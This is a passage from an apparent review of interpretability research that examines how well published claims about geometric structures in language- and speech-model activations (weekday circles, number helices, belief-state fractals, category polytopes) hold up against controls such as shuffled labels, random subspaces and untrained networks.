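The last baseline scores exactly zero at the first layer, before information about the day can reach other tokens. Each pair of days enters the average twice, once in each direction, and the two contributions cancel. Erasure alone therefore cannot produce a clearly negative score.

The comparison with five components is not entirely fair, because the circle intervention erases the rest of the activation and the component swap does not. What remains after the swap may still carry information about the original day. Erasing the rest in both cases would separate the benefit of using the circle from the benefit of removing that information.

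The team plotted the main results layer by layer and gave exact scores for a follow-up on weekdays in Mistral 7B. At layer 8, the circle fitted to the prompts scored −2.58, and a circle fitted within the plane the sparse autoencoder had found scored −2.01. The second score is impressive because the autoencoder had learned from general text rather than from these 49 prompts. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane from layer 8 still scored −2.32, but the ordinary probe from layer 8 scored 0.029. The failed probe is an accidental control, because it used the same number of dimensions and the same erasure but a plane that evidently did not suit the layer. Its score was about what erasure alone would give.

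Engels and colleagues did not report a random-plane control. It would probably also score near zero, because keeping only an activation's component in a random plane erases nearly everything. A more informative control would fit the circle to the days in shuffled order. If the seven days were equidistant, a probe with all six dimensions could fit any order, and writing Monday's point on a shuffled circle into the activation would still bring it closer to Monday than to any other day. The model might then answer correctly even though the circle's order was meaningless. The interventions are good evidence that the model can read the day from the plane, but not that it benefits from the calendar order. This control would work better for months, because five components can reproduce on average only 5/11 of a shuffled circle of twelve centroids.

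### Noise in fitted and random subspaces

Tiblias and colleagues did use random subspaces. They added noise to the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the last token of a date or time, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. They chose the three tasks on which it had been most accurate: comparing dates, picking a season and picking a part of the day. If W is the linear map from activations to positions on the fitted shape, the disturbed activation is

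x′ = x + W⁻¹ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the shape's m dimensions. W is not square, so W⁻¹ has to be a pseudoinverse.

Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when only two dimensions received noise. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise in the whole activation reduced accuracy far more at low σ². This is unsurprising if each of the model's 3,072 dimensions receives the same variance, because the squared length of the noise is then about 1,000 times that of noise in three dimensions.

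Whether the random control was fair depends on the scale of W. If s₁, …, sₘ are the factors by which W stretches its main directions, the noise in the fitted subspace has an average squared length of

σ² (1/s₁² + … + 1/sₘ²)

If m perpendicular unit vectors replaced W, the expected squared length of the noise would be mσ². At the same σ, the fitted noise would be ten times as long as the random noise if every sᵢ were 0.1, and a tenth as long if every sᵢ were 10. Tiblias and colleagues describe the noise as "equivalent" but do not say they matched its length or variance in activation space. Randomly rotating W would match both, because it changes the directions and keeps every sᵢ.

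If the lengths did match, the result is strong. Natural activations vary less along a typical random direction than in the fitted subspace, so random noise of equal length pushes them further outside their usual range. If damage depended only on how unusual the activations became, the random noise would do more damage, not less. The k/d rule also explains why the random control stays harmless for so long. Noise in a random k-dimensional subspace puts only k/d as much variance into the fitted subspace as noise added directly to it, which is 0.1% for three dimensions and 3.3% for 100.

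An intervention can also fail because it hits the wrong token. For a time such as 19:37, the noise fell on the minutes, but the hour is usually enough to answer the question. Tasks with clock times lost the least accuracy, even when noise was added to the whole activation. So a null result doesn't show that the model ignores the shape.

Tiblias and colleagues also found that better-fitting shapes were associated with higher accuracy in three Llama models (Spearman correlation 0.51, p = 0.017). This is weaker evidence that the models use the shapes, because with only three models, much of the variation has to come from differences between tasks, and tasks with four labels get excellent stress scores almost automatically. The correlation was −0.03 across the three models in their main analysis.

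### Adding months in base 10

The evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in base 10 comes from more detailed interventions. Feucht and colleagues used questions about months, weekdays and hours, as well as ordinary sums. They searched the last token's activation for subspaces that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer.

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the subspace from its effect on the output. Take "six months after October" as the source prompt and "two months after April" as the target. If a subspace holds only the starting month, copying its contents from source to target should make the model answer December, two months after October. With h_s and h_t as the two activations, the patched activation is

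h = h_t + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_t)

and training adjusts R until the model gives the predicted answers. The success rate on test pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums. Just before layer 18's MLP, which processes each token separately, the team could replace the starting month with 93.4% accuracy and the number of months with 97.5%. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and the team could now replace the answer with 85.2% accuracy, which places the addition at layer 18. The weekday figures were all above 98%.

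The team then copied activations between tasks. Patching from "6+8=" into a month question should produce February if the model converts 14 to a month. At layer 18, such patches gave the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time, and for months the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. In reverse, patching from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. If both count as correct, these patches gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, and they never raised the probability of a month name.

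This reverse experiment is the most informative because the patched sums for "three" and "fifteen" differed, even though both numbers lead to March and so share a point on the month circle. Even when the model had answered a month question incorrectly, patching produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, which suggests that many errors arise in converting the sum to a month.

Next, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to find circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used the circles to set the sum inside calendar questions. On average, the answers shifted towards the chosen month, weekday or hour, but individual prompts varied a lot. The team also had to place each point at ten times its natural radius, so far from natural activations that a change in the output alone would mean little. The evidence is the match between each chosen number and the resulting answer,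 which general damage would not produce.

### Twenty-eight neurons and a severe control

The team also found that 28 of the 14,336 neurons in the layer-18 MLP had output vectors that kept more than 0.4 of their length when projected onto the answer subspace for sums. By the k/d rule, a random vector would keep about √(16/4,096), or 0.06, so this threshold is far above chance even though the researchers chose it by eye. Around layer 18, the answer subspaces for different tasks also overlapped much more than 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces did.

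The table shows accuracy in per cent after changes to the MLP's neurons, for calendar questions that add no more than one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | The 28 set to zero | All others set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
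| Sums | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Silencing 28 random neurons would be a weak control, because it would probably do as little damage as intervening on a random subspace. A much stricter control is to set all the neurons other than the chosen 28 to zero. This silences about 500 times as many neurons, yet it does less damage in every task than silencing the 28. Reversing the signs of the 28 neurons' activations is also informative, because it preserves their magnitudes. It does more damage than setting them to zero, as one would expect if the signs help to encode the sum.

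The weekday evidence is less clear. Patches from weekdays into sums gave numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In steering, results were most consistent when the team treated Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results, so a null should also be scored with its best numbering. The neuron experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't require a number for each day.

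### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the evidence is consistent because the two teams intervened at different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the day's representation before the model copies it to the last token, at layers 15 to 17, and Feucht and colleagues changed the sum's representation at layer 18.

The disagreement is about the addition itself. Engels and colleagues called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. They also found a circle for the answer on Mistral's last token at layer 25, after subtracting everything the starting day and the duration could explain separately. They suggested that the model might add by combining angles, as small networks trained on modular arithmetic do. But the late circle in Llama-3.1-8B becomes reliable only at layers 22 to 25, which suggests that such a circle may just be how a model stores the finished answer.

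Accuracy on questions that pass the end of the year is weaker evidence against rotation. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when it was higher, including questions that added as many as 24 months. A pure rotation would have no special starting month. But Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B solved 77 of the 78 problems that passed the end of the year. Their problems added at most 12 months, and they used a different prompt and compared only the logits of valid answers, so the difficulty may depend on the test as well as the mechanism.

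The cross-task patches are much harder to reconcile with addition on a month circle, and they should be enough to rule it out for Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has shown that Mistral 7B adds in the same way, and Feucht and colleagues do not assume that their mechanism extends to other models. An experiment could link the studies directly by writing a new month onto the circle at the month's token and checking whether the base-10 sum at layer 18 changes by the right amount.

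### An effect through a dormant pathway

Even a well-matched intervention can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this as an illusion of subspace patching. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for Monday and +1 for Friday, but has no effect on later layers. The second can change the answer but is zero for both days, so it is a dormant pathway.

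Now patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, with Monday at (−1, 0) and Friday at (1, 0). The difference between the days along v is √2, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, which changes the answer even though this coordinate doesn't encode the weekday. It changed because v combines it with the first coordinate, which encodes the weekday but has no effect on the answer. This makes v look as if it carried the weekday. Replacing the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

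If a subspace patch changes the answer and the full patch does not, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. The patched point (0, 1) is also unlike either natural activation. A random subspace would not expose the problem, because it would rarely combine the two coordinates in a way that changes the answer, but a search that selects subspaces for their effect on the output may well find such a combination. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that the illusion also occurs in subspaces with more than one dimension.

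Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion would also reject some intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the practical examples came from how the original study trained and evaluated its subspaces. Real networks spread information over many directions, some of which have little effect later, so an inactive component in a useful direction does not by itself make the direction spurious.

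The weekday circle passes the practical check, since the full replacement worked at least about as well as replacing only the circle. Engels and colleagues also fitted the circle to labels rather than searching for a subspace that changed the answer. Feucht and colleagues did find their subspaces through such a search, so their neuron experiment is important. Silencing the neurons removed existing activity that the model needed to answer correctly.

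Redundancy can produce the opposite error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Erasing one pathway may then change nothing because another still produces the behaviour, so a circle could seem unnecessary even if the model normally uses it.

### Alignment maps that fit random networks

A very flexible search for a subspace can also succeed on a network that doesn't use the proposed algorithm. An alignment map translates an activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for variables in the algorithm, such as the starting day. The researcher swaps those coordinates between prompts, translates back and checks the answer. Distributed alignment search allows only a linear change of coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed non-linear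 maps and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, flexible enough maps can align any network with any algorithm. Their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised language models that could not do the task.

For example, suppose a random network gives every weekday problem a different activation. A flexible map can identify each problem from its activation. When the researcher swaps the day, the map can translate the result into any activation that makes the network output the required answer, even one that no text would produce. The map then does the weekday arithmetic, so the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

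Linear maps have much less freedom, but an 8-dimensional subspace of 4,096 dimensions still takes 8 × 4,088 = 32,704 numbers to specify. Feucht and colleagues trained their subspaces on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested them on 512 others. For weekdays, the pairs came from the roughly 70 prompts that the model answered correctly, so almost every prompt in a test pair also appeared in training. Leaving whole days or durations out of training would be a stricter test, as it is for a circular probe.

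Their other results make overfitting an unlikely explanation. The same search, with the same number of dimensions, failed to isolate the starting month just after the layer-18 MLP, so the search cannot impose an algorithm at every location. Patches between tasks also worked, although the team had trained each subspace on only one task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that high interchange accuracy for one explanation does not rule out equally high accuracy for an incompatible one. A direct control would be to train the search on a false algorithm, such as adding correctly and then applying a fixed shuffle to the weekday names. If the search could also make the model follow that algorithm on days held out from training, its success with the true one would be weak evidence of how the model normally adds.

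## Which published claims met which controls

Few reported shapes have faced more than a handful of the controls described so far. The table below sets ten claims against seven controls. Six of the claims are familiar: the weekday and month circles of Engels and colleagues, the number waves in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, the temporal shapes of Tiblias and colleagues, and the maps of places and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2. The other four are:

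- Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, reported that small transformers arrange their activations like the changing beliefs of an ideal observer.
- Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku places the number of characters so far in a line of text along a twisting curve.
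- Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, described categories such as mammals, birds and fish as the corners of a polytope, the higher-dimensional relative of a polygon.
- Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, found that the activations of speech models go round a circle once per spoken word.

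"Passed" means the real shape clearly beat the control or correctly predicted data left out of the fit. "Failed" means the control did about as well or the prediction was wrong. "Mixed" means the outcome depended on the task, model or measure. "Partial" means the test covered only part of the question, such as new sentences about values already in the fit. "Later" means other researchers ran the test. A dash means no published result turned up, though a test in an appendix is easy to miss. The maps row covers only tests by later researchers.

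| Claim | Shuffled labels | Untrained network | Text statistics | Rival shape | Held-out values | Random subspace | Correction for search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | – | – | – | mixed, later | – | – | partial, later |
| Month circle | – | – | failed, later | – | – | – | – |
| Fourier features of numbers | – | passed, later | mixed, later | – | passed, later | – | – |
| Number helix | passed | – | – | mixed | passed | – | – |
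| Temporal shapes | mixed | – | – | mixed | partial | passed | partial |
| Place and date maps | – | mixed, later | mixed, later | mixed, later | failed, later | – | – |
| Belief states | passed | passed | – | mixed | passed | – | – |
| Character-count curve | – | passed, later | – | – | – | passed | – |
| Category polytopes | mixed | failed, later | failed, later | – | partial | – | – |
| Word-timing circle | – | mixed | passed | – | partial | – | passed |

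The second column includes early training checkpoints and networks with only some weights randomised. For the speech models, simple sound features replace text statistics.

Of the 70 cells, 32 contain a result: 12 passes, 11 mixed outcomes, 4 failures and 5 partial tests. The ten claims are prominent or instructive examples rather than a random sample, so the counts don't describe the field as a whole.

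No control is routine, even here. The original papers report 19 of the 32 tests, most often on held-out data (5 claims) or shuffled labels (4). Only two teams tested networks that were untrained or early in training, and only the speech team compared its shape with simple statistics of the input. Later researchers ran the other 13 tests, which include all four failures, possibly because they chose harder controls. Comparisons with text statistics, for example, gave two failures and two mixed results in five tests.

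All five comparisons with rival shapes or explanations were mixed. The helix, for example, lost to PCA on three of six tasks.

The table shows only two failures among the six familiar claims. Word counts reproduced the month circle, and no map could place a continent that was left out of the fit.

### Belief states and their controls

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. One of these hidden Markov models cycles through three states. The first always emits 0, the second always emits 1, and the third emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who knows the rules but has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it is twice as likely to have come from the second state as from the third. The observer then expects the third state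 next with probability 2/3 and the first state with probability 1/3.

This list of probabilities is the belief state. If η is the current belief and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting token x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, the next belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in each final-layer activation to the correct belief, and recovered a close copy of the fractal.

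When the beliefs were shuffled among the input sequences, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. This collapse is expected, because with 64 predictors and 6,561 possible sequences of eight tokens, the chance R² is only about 1%. It shows that the regression does not produce a fractal when the activations and beliefs are unrelated. But a network that only passed on the last few tokens would also pass this control, because recent tokens usually affect the belief most.

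The training checkpoints are better evidence against that explanation. Even an early network has access to recent tokens, but the fractal emerged gradually, and the regression's error fell as the model's predictions improved. The team also fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and got a similar error on the other 80%.

A transformer might represent only next-token probabilities, which can produce a similar layout. The team could not separate the two explanations using Mess3, because its distances between beliefs nearly match its distances between next-token predictions. They therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, while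 distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

In this second result, the belief geometry appeared only in the joined activations from all layers, not in any single layer. If those activations simply keep the 36 states apart, a regression can map them to any 36 positions, just as it can fit seven weekdays in any order, so a good fit would be weak evidence for the geometry. Shuffling the beliefs among the 36 states, or leaving whole states out of the fit, would test this, but the published shuffle was run only on Mess3.

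Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task without a linear map of beliefs, so the task doesn't require the geometry. They did not test whether their models use the beliefs.

Two later studies add controls suited to ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trains a 110-million-parameter model on text from a larger model, which is steered by a hidden variable that moves between neighbouring states on a ring of eight. One control model learns from unsteered text. Another learns from text with the same eight states, but the variable jumps to any other state with equal probability. Tracking the states still helps this second control model predict the text, and only the ring is removed, so it is a much closer null than shuffled labels.

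*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a language model for simplices that might represent beliefs. A group of SAE directions can also span a simplex by dividing up one variable, without representing any mixture of states. If so, the best single direction should predict as well as the position in the simplex. Only one cluster passed both this kind of predictive test and an intervention test, and the paper presents its findings as preliminary.

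### The character-count curve

To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model must track the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages. In the first three components, the averages formed a curve resembling a helix. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but either a straight line or a helix could produce this fit, because both advance steadily along an axis.

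The ripples in the curve are weak evidence about counting. Gurnee and colleagues showed that similar ripples appear in a toy model in which each point on a circle resembles only its neighbours and all the points must fit into five dimensions. Any ordered variable with this pattern of similarity could produce them.

The interventions are more informative. Removing the leading components of the count averages did much more damage than removing a random subspace of the same dimension, but by the k/d rule, removing the random subspace should do almost no damage. Comparing the effect across tokens is a better control. The damage was large only where the next token was a line break, whereas general damage would have affected other tokens too. Replacing the count within the six-dimensional subspace also changed where the model broke the line.

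The team found attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that compare the count with the line's width. In one such head, the best-matching count and width vectors had a cosine similarity of nearly 1, compared with about 0.25 in the residual stream. A random head in the same layer showed almost no structure. The team had selected the first head for its role in the task, so the best match among all the other heads would be a fairer comparison than one random head.

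*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* provides a training control in a small transformer. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, and accurate line breaks appeared at the same time as the curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the analysis in models that anyone can download. This replication makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one network, and outsiders can use these models to run the missing controls.

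### A circle for every spoken word

Naowarat and colleagues tested ten trained speech models with different designs and training objectives. They grouped words by duration, from 100 to 700 milliseconds, averaged the activations at each time step within a group, and ran PCA on the averages. The top two components held 54% to 79% of the variance in the trained models. In HuBERT, a model that learns by filling in masked stretches of audio, the averages traced almost one full loop from the start of a word to its end.

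For a circle, the team required the angle to increase in proportion to the elapsed share of the word, measured by R², and the path to complete nearly one full turn. All ten models came close to meeting these criteria in at least one layer, and HuBERT's R² was 0.983.

The first criterion is easy to meet. A point moving round an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, with its horizontal and vertical positions following a steady cosine and sine, still gives an R² of about 0.98. Some spirals also meet the criteria, as Naowarat and colleagues note.

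An untrained copy of the speech recogniser Whisper showed no circle, and neither did simple features that record the energy in each frequency band, but an untrained HuBERT traced a flattened loop with a high R². Naowarat and colleagues suggest that the loop might follow the rise and fall of loudness in syllables, since most English words in running speech have only one syllable. A signal that rises and falls once per word traces an ellipse when plotted against a delayed copy of itself, so this could produce a loop without any learning.

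They therefore analyzed individual words instead of averages. Their method predicts a word boundary each time the activation completes a turn. Finding the plane requires known word boundaries, so they estimated it on one set of recordings, tuned the detector on another and tested it on a third. The table gives scores on the tuning set, where they also ran the untrained model. The F-score combines the share of true boundaries found with the share of predicted boundaries that are correct.

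| Method | Boundary F-score (%) | Excess or missing boundaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained HuBERT, PCA plane | 49.1 | −12.9 |
| Trained HuBERT, plane fitted to word timing | 66.0 | −4.6 |
| Untrained HuBERT, PCA plane | 12.8 | −54.0 |
| Untrained HuBERT, plane fitted to word timing | 16.5 | −32.5 |
| True syllable boundaries | 85.5 | +33.9 |

On the final test set, the better plane scored 64.3%. An earlier method that looks for sudden changes in the activations scored 43.9%, but it does not use known word boundaries, so the untrained model is the fairer comparison. Using syllable boundaries scored higher overall because so many words have one syllable. On longer words, the circle did better than syllable boundaries and produced far fewer false boundaries.

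The untrained model's loop therefore came mostly from averaging, while the trained model's loop also appeared in individual words. The team ran this test only on HuBERT, so the evidence for circles in the other nine models still comes from averages.

### Polytopes made of random words

Park and colleagues studied unembedding vectors, one per token, which a model compares with its final activation to score possible next tokens. They whitened these vectors and took categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. For each category they estimated a vector ℓ on which the category's words have nearly equal projections and other words project to about zero. The vectors for mammal, bird and fish are then the corners of a polytope. Their theory also predicts that

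ℓ_parent · (ℓ_child − ℓ_parent) = 0

so the direction that separates mammals from animals in general is at right angles to the one for animals.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that random data give similar results. They made five categories of about 100 unrelated words each and got a simplex much like the one for animals. Animal categories also formed polytopes when they replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones. Words for joy projected to about zero on the vector for sadness, although one would expect a negative projection for opposites.

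A short calculation shows why. Suppose the word vectors are meaningless, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The vector for a category is then the average of its words. If the parent has n words, its vector has a squared length of 1/n. If all the child's words also belong to the parent, the product of the two category vectors is 1/n as well, and the difference is exactly zero. This works for any list of words and any part of that list. (The worked example in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses sums instead of averages, for which this relation fails, but the argument holds with averages.)

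The corners of the simplex are just as easy to get. A few points in general position in a high-dimensional space always form a simplex. With 100 random words per category and the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, a category's own words would project to about 1 on its average vector and other words to about 0, with a scatter of 0.2. A plot of the words used in the fit will therefore show neat clusters at the corners, whatever the categories are.

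Park and colleagues ran controls that address part of this objection. For each of 593 noun categories in Gemma-2B, they estimated a vector from 70% of the category's words and tested it on the rest. Projections onto this vector were close to 1 for the held-out words and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the word vectors, the projections of held-out words were also close to 0, as the calculation predicts for words not used to estimate the vector.

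When the team used every word, the right angles remained after shuffling, so they came from the overlapping word lists. The team then drew a separate 70% sample for each category, so a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's words. With shuffled vectors, the cosine fell to about −0.2, close to the −0.19 calculated for meaningless vectors when the child has a third of the parent's words. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed near zero, because words in a real category share a direction and two samples of them have similar averages.

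The held-out words are good evidence that each category has its own direction. The polytope adds little, since any set of such directions would form one. Park and colleagues also added a parent's vector to the final activation and found that this changed the relative scores of plant and animal words, but not of mammal and reptile words. This is not independent evidence, because no layers follow the change, so its effect on the scores is just the product of the same vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes such hierarchies to the text, in which case even the shared directions would come from word counts.

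### Proposed standards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers report six things. For a weekday ring, these would be:

1. the prompts and layers under study, the shapes allowed and the measure of fit
2. how much error the best shape leaves
3. whether the evidence picks out one shape, or which others fit equally well
4. how far the result varies with the prompts, random seeds and analysis choices
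5. the result of the same analysis on explicit null models
6. whether the claim is about description, prediction or cause, and which alternatives remain

The third item comes from the paper's account of an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network. If q is a question drawn from a chosen set μ, the explanation e has an average error of

L(e) = average over q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

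where D measures the disagreement. The network's behaviour identifies an explanation only if no other has an equally low error. Questions about the seven weekdays alone, for example, cannot separate a continuous circle from seven separate points.

According to the paper, researchers should state the nulls, uncertainty and scope explicitly, but the notation is optional. The paper describes the work of Shi and colleagues (2024), who added hypothesis tests to circuit scores, as the closest existing practice. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour, and one common score measures how much the output changes when researchers disable everything else.

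Nine of the ten claims in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the table cannot show whether the proposal changed anyone's practice. Some papers from 2026 name their controls. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) lists shuffled categories, an untrained model, shuffled layers and several plotting methods, and states the result expected from each. The first three are null models, but comparing plotting methods is not, because all the methods use the same activations and can show the same chance pattern.

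*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) divides the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into clusters, each with its own set of PCA directions, and measures how well these match from one cluster to the next. Replacing the PCA directions with random ones raised one measure of mismatch from 0.554 to 1.002 and another from 0.206 to 0.644, which shows that both measures depend on the directions. The test is easy to pass, though, because PCA directions are fitted to the data and random ones aren't. Running PCA on an untrained network's activations would be a stricter control.

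### The case against requiring every control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in a search that was partly exploratory, and requiring seven controls on each of its 1,000 GPT-2 clusters would probably have stopped the search.

Some controls are also irrelevant to some claims. A random rotation can never provide evidence against a shape. Word counts reproduce the month circle, but that is not evidence for or against a model using the circle. A fixed list of controls would make researchers run tests that could not change their conclusions.

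The compute required is a weaker objection to most controls. Shuffling labels and resampling prompts can reuse saved activations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several other nulls need at most one pass through the network. Interventions take more compute. Modell steered 1,400 prompts towards 70 years at each of 32 layers, which took about 100 GPU-hours, and compared the results only with unsteered runs. Repeating this 20 times with random curves would take about 2,000 GPU-hours. Using only the best layer would cut that to around 60, which seems reasonable for a claim that the model uses the curve.

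Other researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics, or judge an explanation by whether it is useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many improved methods are statistical remedies, and that a test of usefulness also needs a null. The speech study supports the point about usefulness, because its word detector is a practical test and the untrained model's low score links the detector's success to training.

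The most serious problem with a compulsory list of controls is that weak controls would count as much as strong ones. Shuffling labels sentence by sentence, intervening in a random plane, and holding out sentences about values that also appear in the training data would each fill a cell in the table, but a shape with no meaningful order could pass the first and third tests. A requirement to name and test the strongest rival explanation would be shorter and harder to satisfy with a weak test.
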